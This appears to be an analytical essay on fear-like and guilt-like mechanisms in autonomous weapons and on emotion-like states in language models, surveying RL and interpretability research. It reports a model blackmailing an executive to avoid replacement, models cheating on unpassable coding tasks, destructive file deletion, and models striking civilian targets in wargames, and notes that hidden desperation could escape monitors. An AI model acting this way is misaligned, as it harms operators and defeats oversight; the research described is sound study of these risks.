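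A robot's fear of its own destruction is part of *L*. If *L* is 10, of which 9 is the value the software puts on the robot's survival and 1 is everything else a hostile man could damage, the threshold for firing is 50%. The robot therefore fires at a man who is 70% likely to be hostile. Without the 9, the threshold rises to 91%, and the robot holds its fire on the same evidence. The anxious police officers who fired on weaker evidence behaved as if their *L* had gone up.

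Self-preservation doesn't always favour shooting. A drone that can fly away might do so rather than shoot, just as a frightened soldier might hide. But a robot guarding a road can't leave without abandoning its job, so shooting first may be its best protection.

### Can an expendable robot afford to wait?

The first advantage Arkin claims for robots in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* is that they do not need self-preservation "as a foremost drive, if at all", so they can act conservatively when they are unsure of a target. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he adds that they could follow a "first-do-no-harm" strategy and take on risk to protect civilians. Armies teach soldiers to do this too, but he says some find it difficult in practice.

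The firing rule supports him, and more strongly if the robot can wait for better evidence. Suppose that in ten seconds the robot will be close enough to see for certain what the tube is. Let *w* be the chance that a hostile man does his damage in that time. Waiting has an expected loss of *pwL*, so it is better than firing at once if *pwL* < (1 − *p*)*C*.

With *p* at 0.7, *w* at 0.5 and *C* at 10, firing at once has an expected loss of 3. Waiting has an expected loss of 3.5 for the robot that values its own survival, so it fires, but only 0.35 for the expendable robot, which therefore waits.

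But the robot is expendable only if its commander treats it that way. Ukraine can presumably accept losing one of its many ground robots at a roadblock. An army with a single expensive prototype may be less willing to lose it, especially if the enemy could recover its software from the wreck. The mission can also make *L* high again, even if nobody programmed the robot to protect itself. If the robot is the only defense between an enemy column and a bridge, losing the robot means losing the bridge.

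Nearby soldiers are a more serious problem for Arkin's argument. If a platoon is asleep behind the robot, a man with a rocket launcher threatens thirty people, and *L* might be 40. This lowers the threshold to 0.20, well below the threshold for the robot that feared only for itself. Arkin wants armies to use these robots in narrow situations alongside human soldiers, where the robots are least free to wait before firing.

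Some fights also leave no time to wait. Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) predicts that, especially in air combat, the time available for life-or-death decisions will often be too short for a human. A machine can decide faster, but an incoming missile may still arrive before it has gathered enough evidence. As *w* approaches 1, waiting becomes no better than sparing a hostile target.

A simple rule can limit all of these pressures. If commanders set the ethical governor's required certainty at 0.9, the robot must hold its fire when its certainty is only 0.7, whatever it is protecting. The law gives no percentage, but a threshold of 0.20 would be incompatible with the duty to treat people as civilians when their status is in doubt.

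A high *C* therefore adds nothing to a fixed threshold of 0.91, since both stop the same shots. To improve on the threshold, a fear-like mechanism would have to recognise dangerous situations that the rule-writers did not list, so it would have to learn.

### Intrinsic fear

Reinforcement learning trains a software agent to find, by trial and error, the actions that earn the most reward. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) addresses a weakness of these agents. As an agent gets better at avoiding a disaster, its recent experience contains fewer examples of it. The neural network that guides the agent then loses what it learned about the danger, and the agent returns to the behavior that causes the disaster. Lipton and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that has to hit a few pedestrians now and then to retain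 what it learned about avoiding them.

A second network, the fear model, estimates the chance of a disaster within a set number of steps. After each disaster, the system stores the last few moments before it as dangerous and the earlier moments as safe. Half of the fear model's training examples are always dangerous moments, so it keeps training on them however rare disasters become.

The agent learns to value each action at this target:

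target = *r* + max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *λF*(*s*′)

- ***r*** is the reward for the action.
- ***s*′** is the situation that the action leads to.
- **max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)** is the reward that the agent expects from then on if it picks the best next action, *a*′.
- ***F*(*s*′)** is the fear model's estimate, from 0 to 1, that disaster is close.
- ***λ*** is the "fear factor", which sets how much fear counts.

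In one test, a player on a hill earned up to 1 point a turn, with more points for standing higher, and died if it walked off the edge. *λ* was 40, so a 50% chance of disaster subtracted 20 points, which would take at least twenty turns to earn. Ordinary agents soon learned to avoid the edge, but with further training they began walking uphill until they fell. All the agents with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 runs.

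The warning has to come early enough for the agent to avoid the disaster. In a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, a fear model that learned to recognise only the last five moves before a fall was often useless, because by then nothing could save the pole. Lipton and colleagues extended the warning to twenty moves. They also tried showing an ordinary agent its past disasters more often, without a fear model, and found no improvement.

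In three Atari games, the fearful agents scored higher than ordinary ones. They also lost fewer lives in Asteroids, but about as many in Seaquest. Lipton and colleagues suspect that the Seaquest agents had learned to trade lives for points.

The Seaquest result should concern weapon designers because the "disasters" in these games were the agent's own deaths. A Seaquest player earns points by shooting fish, so the fearful agents probably shot more than the fearless ones. Engineers would have to count a civilian's death as the disaster to get restraint from the same method.

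Even that would not be enough, because *F* scores situations rather than actions. A robot with a civilian in its sights is one step from disaster whether or not it is about to fire, so it would learn to keep away from civilians. That would be fine for a drone hunting tanks, but a robot guarding a shelter has to stay near them. The penalty would need to apply to firing itself.

Lipton and colleagues also proved a limit on how much reward a fearful agent gives up. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the fear model is accurate, and the best strategy enters danger zones at most a fraction *ε* of the time, the average loss is at most *λε*. With *λ* at 40 and *ε* at 1%, that is 0.4. But a robot patrolling a city might be near civilians 20% of the time, which would raise the limit to 8. The robot can earn at most 1, so that limit guarantees nothing. The proof is useful only for agents that rarely need to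 go near danger, and robots in urban fighting would need to do so often.

### Newer fear signals

Lipton and colleagues' agents had to experience disasters before they could fear them. Outside a simulator, a weapon that learned this way would have to kill civilians before it could fear doing so. Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) tried to teach fear by example instead in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*. Their agent had to reach a goal along a pavement without stepping into the road. Stepping into the road ended the attempt but gave no penalty to learn from. They showed a memory network 38 short image sequences of someone approaching the danger and 38 safe ones. The agent then lost reward whenever its own last few views looked too much like the dangerous sequences.

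Agents without a fear-like mechanism survived an average of 115 steps out of a possible 150. Agents with one averaged 129 steps at the most sensitive setting, 135 at the medium setting and 108 at the least sensitive. Hardly any agents reached the goal. The average reward was 0.001 or less at every setting, compared with 0.77 for an earlier method that started from a known good strategy.

An earlier version, which compared single images, failed in a more worrying way. It gave the agent a small constant penalty, and the agent could best stop it by walking into the road, which ended the attempt. These agents lasted only 61 steps. A weapon under a constant penalty might also learn to end its missions quickly, perhaps by shooting whatever triggered its fear-like response.

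Self-driving research has produced better results. In *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) calculate fear as a weighted average of the predicted chance of a safety violation and the software's uncertainty about its predictions. If fear exceeds a threshold, the car hands control to an expert, which can be a person or another program. The threshold falls when recent events have differed from the software's predictions, so the car hands over control sooner in unfamiliar places.

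If the two numbers have equal weight, and the software estimates only a 10% chance of a crash but has an uncertainty of 0.7, its fear is 0.4. With a threshold of 0.3, the car hands over control even though it has not recognised any particular danger. An armed robot could likewise hold its fire in an unfamiliar scene because its uncertainty is high.

Hu and colleagues tested the trained software on 100 simulated traffic scenes not used in its training, in which other drivers behaved dangerously. It crashed in 13.2% of them, compared with 29.0% for an older fear-based method and 43.8% for ordinary reinforcement learning. It drove only about 5% slower than the ordinary software, so it did not get these results by driving very slowly.

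It is less clear how much of this comes from fear, because the expert also taught the software how to drive. In tests with a real wheeled robot, the new method succeeded in all 80 runs and ordinary reinforcement learning in 47. A method that learned from an expert but had no fear signal succeeded in 70. Most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning may therefore have come from the expert's teaching.

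*Brain-SAD* (Rong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) criticises the older method because its fear depends only on the current situation. A car in the next lane produces the same fear whether its driver is going straight on or about to turn across your path. The paper's software predicts the next few moments and uses the prediction to choose between normal driving and an emergency response. It bases the fear penalty on an action's likely consequences, which is close to what a weapon would need.

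### Unfamiliar dangers and too much fear

A learned danger signal responds to dangers that resemble those in its training data. Suppose engineers train a fear model to recognise surrender using thousands of images of soldiers raising their hands. The model may produce no danger signal about shooting a man who crawls out of a wrecked vehicle with his rifle still slung across his back, because he looks more like the fighters in its data than the surrendering soldiers.

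Measuring uncertainty helps if the software detects that a scene is new to it, but Hu and colleagues warn that it may not. Their fear signal can be wrong when sensors fail or a scene is highly unusual, so help may come too late or when it isn't needed. Smoke, jamming and deliberate deception make both conditions normal in war. When its uncertainty is high, a car can also brake or request help from an expert, but a drone can't request help if its radio is jammed.

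Engineers could turn the fear up to compensate. If *C* is 10,000 and *L* is 10, the robot fires only when it is more than 99.9% certain, and it will probably never be that certain about a person. That would make it useless as a weapon, so its commanders would soon lower the fear setting or leave the robot at base.

These problems suggest limiting the signal to an extra veto, like MinAI. It could stop an attack or refer it to a person, but never make firing easier. Engineers could test whether it prevents unlawful shots that the governor lets through, but these four studies used games, simulated worlds or vehicles, and none tested a weapon.

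### Fear of punishment

The laws of war already rely on another kind of fear, the fear of punishment. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) explains that the Fourth Geneva Convention and its first Additional Protocol oblige states to prosecute grave breaches, such as deliberately attacking civilians, partly to deter such crimes. A soldier tempted to shoot a prisoner may hold back because he expects to go to jail, and punishing a soldier who does shoot may deter others. The report cites research that links more certain punishment to fewer offences, so a severe sentence that courts rarely impose may not frighten anyone.

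The threat of prison cannot deter a machine, because it has no life outside prison to lose and no dread of losing it. A programmer could add a "punishment" term to its calculations, but this would only be another way of raising *C*. Societies threaten soldiers because they cannot directly change how much a soldier cares about a prisoner's life, whereas a programmer can change *C* directly.

Deterrence is only one reason to punish, however, and Sparrow's *Killer Robots* is about justice. He imagines an aircraft with advanced artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. It has made no error about who they are. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. He asks whom we should put on trial, and his argument runs like this:

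1. A war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it.
2. Blaming the programmers is unfair if they warned the army about the risk, or if the machine has learned to make choices that they could not predict.
3. Blaming the commander is unfair if the machine really chose its own target.
4. Blaming the machine makes sense only if we could punish it, and punishment requires suffering.
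5. So using such machines in war is wrong.

On the fourth step, Sparrow argues that docking a robot's wages, locking it up or destroying it would be punishment only if the robot suffered in a way that moved us, so that we would feel we had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. He doubts that machines will ever suffer in this way. If they did, losing one in battle would be as bad as losing a soldier, and armies would have no reason to prefer robots to soldiers.

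Zac Cogley, who defended machine guilt in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* in The Gradient, calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection and tries to answer it. Blame might prompt a robot with machine guilt to correct itself, but engineers can already correct a faulty weapon by changing its software or taking it out of service. A dead soldier's family may want more than a repair, and Sparrow is right that they can't get it from a machine that is unable to suffer.

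His third step is weaker. He accepts that a commander who fires long-range artillery is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place, because the commander knew the risk. He thinks the comparison fails for a machine that truly makes its own choices, and likens such machines to child soldiers, who act for themselves but cannot bear full responsibility. But he also says the autonomous weapons of his day were still like artillery. The drone that hit Zaporizhzhia seems closer to a stray shell than to a child soldier, since its operators chose the gas station and sent it there.

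### Deterring the people behind the weapon

Even if an autonomous weapon can't be frightened, fear of the courts could still restrain the people who build and deploy it. Arkin wants scientists, industrialists, policymakers, commanders and soldiers all held responsible for violations they contributed to. Deterrence might even work better on designers than on soldiers under fire, because a designer choosing a firing threshold has months to think about the consequences.

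Human Rights Watch doubts that the law would hold commanders responsible for a robot's unlawful acts. A commander who uses a robot to murder civilians is guilty of a crime, but one who sends it out in good faith usually is not. Commanders can also be guilty of failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, but a robot cannot commit a crime because it cannot form criminal intent. Even if courts ignored this problem, a commander might escape liability because they did not know what the robot would do or could not stop it in time.

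Heller thinks critics greatly exaggerate these gaps and sees no significant difference between soldiers and autonomous weapons in criminal responsibility. His view is reasonable for honest mistakes, since a soldier's reasonable mistake is usually not a crime either. The difference is larger for reckless killing, because a court can convict a soldier who fires into a crowd without caring who is there, but when a robot fires into a crowd, prosecutors have to find a person who was reckless earlier.

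Human Rights Watch asks whether one robot's unlawful attack would put commanders on notice about every robot of the same model. It should, at least when the robots run the same software, because they probably all have the same fault. One soldier's crime is much weaker evidence about the rest of the platoon. A commander who kept using the robots without an investigation would have a poor excuse for a second attack.

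Lawsuits could put pressure on manufacturers, but in the United States they would rarely succeed. According to Human Rights Watch, the military is immune from suits over its combat activities in wartime, and its contractors are immune too if they followed government specifications and did not deliberately mislead the military. If a warning in the manual moves the blame to the buyer, as in Sparrow's second step, a manufacturer can also protect itself by adding warnings instead of making the weapon safer.

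Legislators could narrow these immunities, and armies could require a named officer to accept responsibility for each deployment, as Arkin's design does. What officers fear will then affect the numbers they choose. An officer who expects an inquiry into every civilian death has a reason to ask for a high *C*. If the same officer expects trouble only for losing an expensive robot, a high *L* is safest for his career, and the robot will shoot sooner.

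## Do emotion-like states in today's AI models change how restrained they are?

Engineers have to build a guilt variable or a fear signal into a weapon deliberately, but a large language model may develop something similar without anyone designing it. Models such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude learn to predict text from a large amount of human writing. What people in that writing do next often depends on whether they are frightened, angry or calm, so a model predicts better if it keeps track of their emotions. Companies then train the model to play a helpful assistant, and in that role it draws on what it learned about people. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models acquire emotion-like states in this way.

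If a weapon contained a language model, its makers would have to check the assumption that it cannot panic or want revenge.

Armed forces already use language models, mainly for planning and analysis. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists the American programmes. Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 3 that Scale AI adapted for military planning, dates from November 2024. In the same month, Claude became available on a cloud service for classified work. Thunderforge, a prototype that began in March 2025, uses language models to draft operation plans and test them in automated wargames under human supervision. In June and July 2025, the Pentagon gave contracts to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The July contracts cover targeting as well as planning.

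Nothing on Drinkall's list is a language model that fires a weapon by itself. But a model that proposes targets can still affect who dies, especially if the officer approving them has only 45 seconds to review each one.

### Finding an emotion inside a model

Sofroniew and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. They chose 171 emotion words and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, about a character who felt that emotion. The stories could not use the word itself. While a model processes text, its internal activity is a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged this activity over the stories about one emotion and subtracted the average over all the emotions:

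*v*(desperate) = average activity in "desperate" stories − average activity across all emotions

They then removed patterns that were also common in neutral text. They call the result an emotion vector.

The emotion vectors respond to what a sentence means, not just to emotional words. The researchers tested this by giving the model a sentence about taking a painkiller and changing only the dose. The vectors' activity changed as the dose went from safe to dangerous.

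The researchers could also add a vector to the model's activity while it worked, which they call steering:

*h*′ = *h* + *s* × *v*

Here *h* is the model's normal activity and *s* is the strength. At a strength of 0.05, the addition is 5% of the activity's typical size. A negative strength weakens the emotion.

These vectors fit the definition of an emotion-like mechanism, though the researchers do not claim that the model feels anything. They found no sign of a lasting mood, whereas Arkin and Ulam's guilt variable lasts for a whole mission. The vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the current text. But a language model can draw on earlier text, so an alarming message could still affect what it does much later.

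### Desperation and calm

In one test, the model ran a company's email. It learned that the company was about to replace it, and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues counted how often it blackmailed him, using a strength of 0.05 in either direction:

| Change to the model | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| More desperate | 72% |
| Less desperate | 0% |
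| More calm | 0% |
| Less calm | 66% |

The researchers had to use an early version of the model, because the released version too often recognised the situation as a test.

Other emotions had less obvious effects. A little anger increased blackmail, but a lot of anger reduced it because the model told the whole company about the affair and lost its leverage. The lower blackmail rate in that case didn't reflect more restraint. Making the model less nervous led to more blackmail and fewer moral doubts. More happiness and more sadness both reduced blackmail, so the effect doesn't depend only on whether an emotion is pleasant.

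In a second test, the researchers gave the model seven programming tasks that it could not pass honestly. It could admit this or cheat. It cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers strongly weakened desperation and about 70% of the time when they strongly increased it. Increasing calm reduced cheating from about 65% to about 10%.

The desperate model often cheated without sounding desperate. In one transcript, it worked through the problem in calm, professional language. If a weapon's software behaved like this, an officer reading its written reasoning would see no warning.

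Steering shows that these states can cause misconduct, but not how often they become that strong without it. Some evidence suggests that they matter in normal operation. Sofroniew and colleagues ran six versions of the blackmail scenario 50 times each without steering, and the desperate vector tended to be more active in the versions that produced more blackmail. Six versions are too few to establish much more than this correlation.

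### Calm can make a model careless

Later work on a stronger model suggests that calm does not always make models behave better, which would mean designers cannot simply turn it up. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, examines destructive actions in programming work, such as deleting files that the user wanted to keep. Researchers took real transcripts, cut them off just before the destructive step, and had an earlier version of the model continue from there.

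Making the model more peaceful or relaxed led it to deliberate less and do more damage. Frustration and paranoia made it deliberate more and do less damage, as did traits such as caution and perfectionism. Anthropic suspects that positive emotions push the model to act immediately, while negative ones make it stop and think.

The two sets of results are compatible because they involve different kinds of misconduct. The blackmailing model was under threat and looked for an extreme way out, which desperation encouraged. The model that deleted files was not under threat and didn't stop to check. A nervous model might do better in both situations, since reducing nervousness also increased blackmail. In a weapon, the calm that prevents a panicked shot might also prevent a second look at the target.

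Guilt-like states did not reliably restrain the model either. In one training task, a bug had removed the tool for deleting files, so the model considered emptying them instead. A pattern researchers had labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active, but the model emptied the files anyway. Anthropic's later system card for Mythos 5 also describes occasional reckless actions that the model internally represents as transgressive. Unlike Arkin and Ulam's guilt variable, a guilt-like state that arises by accident has no guaranteed effect on what the machine does.

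Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, found a similar benefit from mild negative emotion in Qwen3-8B, a much smaller Chinese model. They adjusted a state's pleasantness, intensity and sense of control, each on a scale from −10 to 10. On a test of harmful requests, setting pleasantness to −3 cut the risk of unsafe answers by 52.7% compared with a neutral state, and setting intensity to −3 cut it by 21.7%.

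A greater sense of control improved safety even more, by an average of 68.3% at +6, but at that setting the model often gave a generic refusal. Refusing is usually the right response to a harmful request, so these refusals score well on the test. A weapon that refused everything would be as useless as the gun with the broken firing pin, but a test containing only harmful requests cannot detect that problem.

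### Are these states really emotions?

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, proposes that the vectors track situations rather than emotions. The vector the researchers call "desperation" might represent having few options left. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a vector made from stories about desperate characters would pick up the situation too. This could explain why a model with more "desperation" cheats in a composed tone. It might also explain why signs of hope and satisfaction rose as Mythos Preview finished an incorrect proof, since the model was still in the situation of someone completing a task.

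Steering cannot settle the question, because adding the emotion vector might make the model more desperate or might make it act as if it had fewer options than it does. Peiris suggests comparing emotion vectors with other measurements of the same misconduct, particularly when a model hid what it had done.

A state's effect matters more than its name for predicting whether a weapon will shoot. A state that arises when options run out and makes extreme measures more likely functions partly like desperation, whatever it represents. The name matters more for safety monitoring because, if Peiris is right, a monitor built to detect desperation or anger could miss a model planning something dangerous in a situation that people don't usually describe in emotional terms.

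### Putting a model in a mood

Few people outside the companies that make the largest models can change those models' internal activity, but anyone can write an upsetting prompt. In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prompted four small models to imagine a scene that would cause anger, anxiety, sadness or happiness. The models then played the Iowa Gambling Task, developed to study patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the region whose loss seems to weaken pity. Players draw 100 cards, each from one of four decks. Two decks pay $100 a card but lose money overall because of large penalties, while the other two pay $50 a card and make money overall.

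On average, the induced emotions made no significant difference. Anger affected some models, but not all in the same way. In the simplest setup, two Qwen models tried fewer decks in the first ten rounds when angry, by 0.85 and 0.87 standard deviations, while Llama 3.1 and GPT-oss tried more, by 0.56 and 0.33. One angry Qwen model settled on a deck about 11 rounds earlier than usual, a difference too large to attribute to chance. In a version where GPT-oss kept notes on its strategy, it was less likely to recover from a bad start when angry.

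A targeting program that settled early on "hostile" and ignored later evidence would repeat the mistake of the Vincennes crew. But these results would not let an engineer predict whether a model would make that mistake just from knowing that it was in an anger-like state.

A user's own emotions seem to have even smaller effects. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) added short statements of fear, anger and four other emotions to the start of users' questions. Accuracy usually changed only slightly, and the changes depended on the task and the model. These results don't show whether restraint changed, though, because a model could answer exam questions equally well whatever emotion the user expresses and still become more willing to hurt someone.

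*Outraged AI* (2025) comes closer to studying revenge. It compared 4,068 agents, running on four language models, with 1,017 people in a game where a bystander can give up something to punish a player who has treated another unfairly. It concludes that emotion influences the models' decisions to punish more than the sacrifice required. However, the punishment in this game falls on the offender. To study the worst revenge in war, which falls on people who did nothing, researchers would have to let the agents punish the offender's innocent neighbours.

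Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, tested emotions in situations more like war. They steered small models towards anger, fear and four other emotions, using descriptions of real events that had caused those emotions. The models then made choices in strategic games, some of which used scenarios from the board game Diplomacy. One was an escalation game, in which players keep raising their bids to avoid losing what they have already spent, much as governments sometimes commit more to a failing war.

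The emotions changed the models' choices, but the changes were often unstable, and some models' choices shifted in the opposite direction from people's. Fear may also have been hard to induce, so an experiment that finds little effect of fear may have produced little of it. In a separate check, the researchers steered a family of models one layer at a time and asked the models to name their emotion. Steering towards anger made "anger" the leading answer in up to 29 of 88 layers, while steering towards fear made "fear" the leading answer in at most 7.

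### Language models in simulated wars

Drinkall measured breaches of the laws of war in 90 simulated crises set in three regions. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 made decisions for the countries involved. All three models attacked civilian objects, which violates the principle of distinction, and their breach rates ranged from 16.7% to 66.7%. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. Defense Llama comes from the same family as Llama 3.1, the worst performer, but Scale AI has trained it further for military use, so it may behave quite differently.

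The models also accepted more civilian harm as a crisis went on. The average casualty score of their attacks rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. The models might only have been continuing a familiar kind of story, in which wars get worse, or responding to an opponent that was also escalating, though in soldiers we might suspect growing anger.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders in 21 nuclear crises. No model chose to give way or withdraw, though they sometimes reduced the violence. According to Peiris, the models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the crises. People might do the same in a game where nobody really dies, so it is important to compare the models with people. Payne cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, in which older models were significantly more aggressive than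 national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

Deadlines greatly changed the results of Payne's games. Claude won all six of its games against other models without a deadline but only two of six with one. GPT-5.2 won none of its four games without a deadline and six of eight with one. Payne describes one model that was passive in open-ended games but became willing to launch a strategic nuclear attack when it faced imminent defeat at a deadline.

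A perfectly calm player would also take more risks if waiting meant certain defeat, so the added risk-taking isn't clear evidence of desperation. The scenarios also changed along with the deadlines, so time pressure may not be the only cause.

Models have also escalated outside Payne's games. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which five models chose from 27 actions over a simulated 14 days, and all were prone to sudden escalation. The wording of a scenario may matter as much as any emotion. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) reports that prospect theory, which holds that people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, also applies to language models. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) examines whether prompting a model in another language can make it more restrained, because models learn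 different cultural associations from text in each language.

Neither Drinkall nor Payne varied the emotional wording or measured emotion vectors, so the link between emotion-like states and unlawful attacks is untested. Peiris suggests measuring the vectors during wargames. For a stronger test, researchers could run Drinkall's crises many times while strengthening or weakening the vectors for desperation, calm and nervousness, using a random vector of the same size as a control. They would need to count both the civilian objects each version of the model attacked and the justified attacks it failed to make.

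### From a text model to a weapon

Most of this research has little to do with a drone that only matches camera images to categories. Software doesn't need to represent despair to learn to tell a tank from a lorry. It is still reasonable to assume that such a weapon is emotionless, unless someone has programmed it to act on less evidence when it is under attack.

The assumption is weakest for the weapons that might be best at recognising surrender. Software needs information about how frightened people behave to interpret the actions of a man crawling out of a wrecked vehicle. Training on human writing could supply that information, but it also seems to produce the emotion-like states. Adding images would not necessarily remove these states, since Lin and colleagues' steering method also works on models that take both text and images.

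Blackmail and cheating on programming tests are very different from deciding whether to shoot. But the conditions that activated the desperate vector have military counterparts. In one ordinary programming session, it became active when Claude noticed how much of its text allowance it had used with the work still unfinished. A drone with a failing battery and no confirmed target would be in a similar position. We can only guess whether a model controlling that drone would accept weaker evidence for a target, because nobody has published such a test.

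Training a model for military use could also change these states. Sofroniew and colleagues found that training Claude as an assistant made it more brooding and reflective and less spiteful and exuberant. Training a model to find targets quickly might have the opposite effect, and tests on the commercial version would not show this.

Engineers can measure a model's emotion-like states more directly than officers can measure a soldier's anger. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest monitoring emotion vectors while a model works and calling in a person when desperation or anger gets too high. If a drone's radio is jammed and it can't reach a person, it could hold its fire instead. Sofroniew and colleagues also warn that training a model not to express emotions might only teach it to hide them, so an army that trained a weapon to sound calm could make its desperation harder to detect.

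A rule outside the model would give better protection. If a language model proposed attacks and Arkin's ethical governor checked them, no emotion-like state in the model could switch off the ban on attacking hospitals. But the governor also needs an estimate of how certain it is that the target is an enemy. If the same model supplied that estimate, desperation might raise it from 0.7 to 0.95, and the governor would allow the attack.
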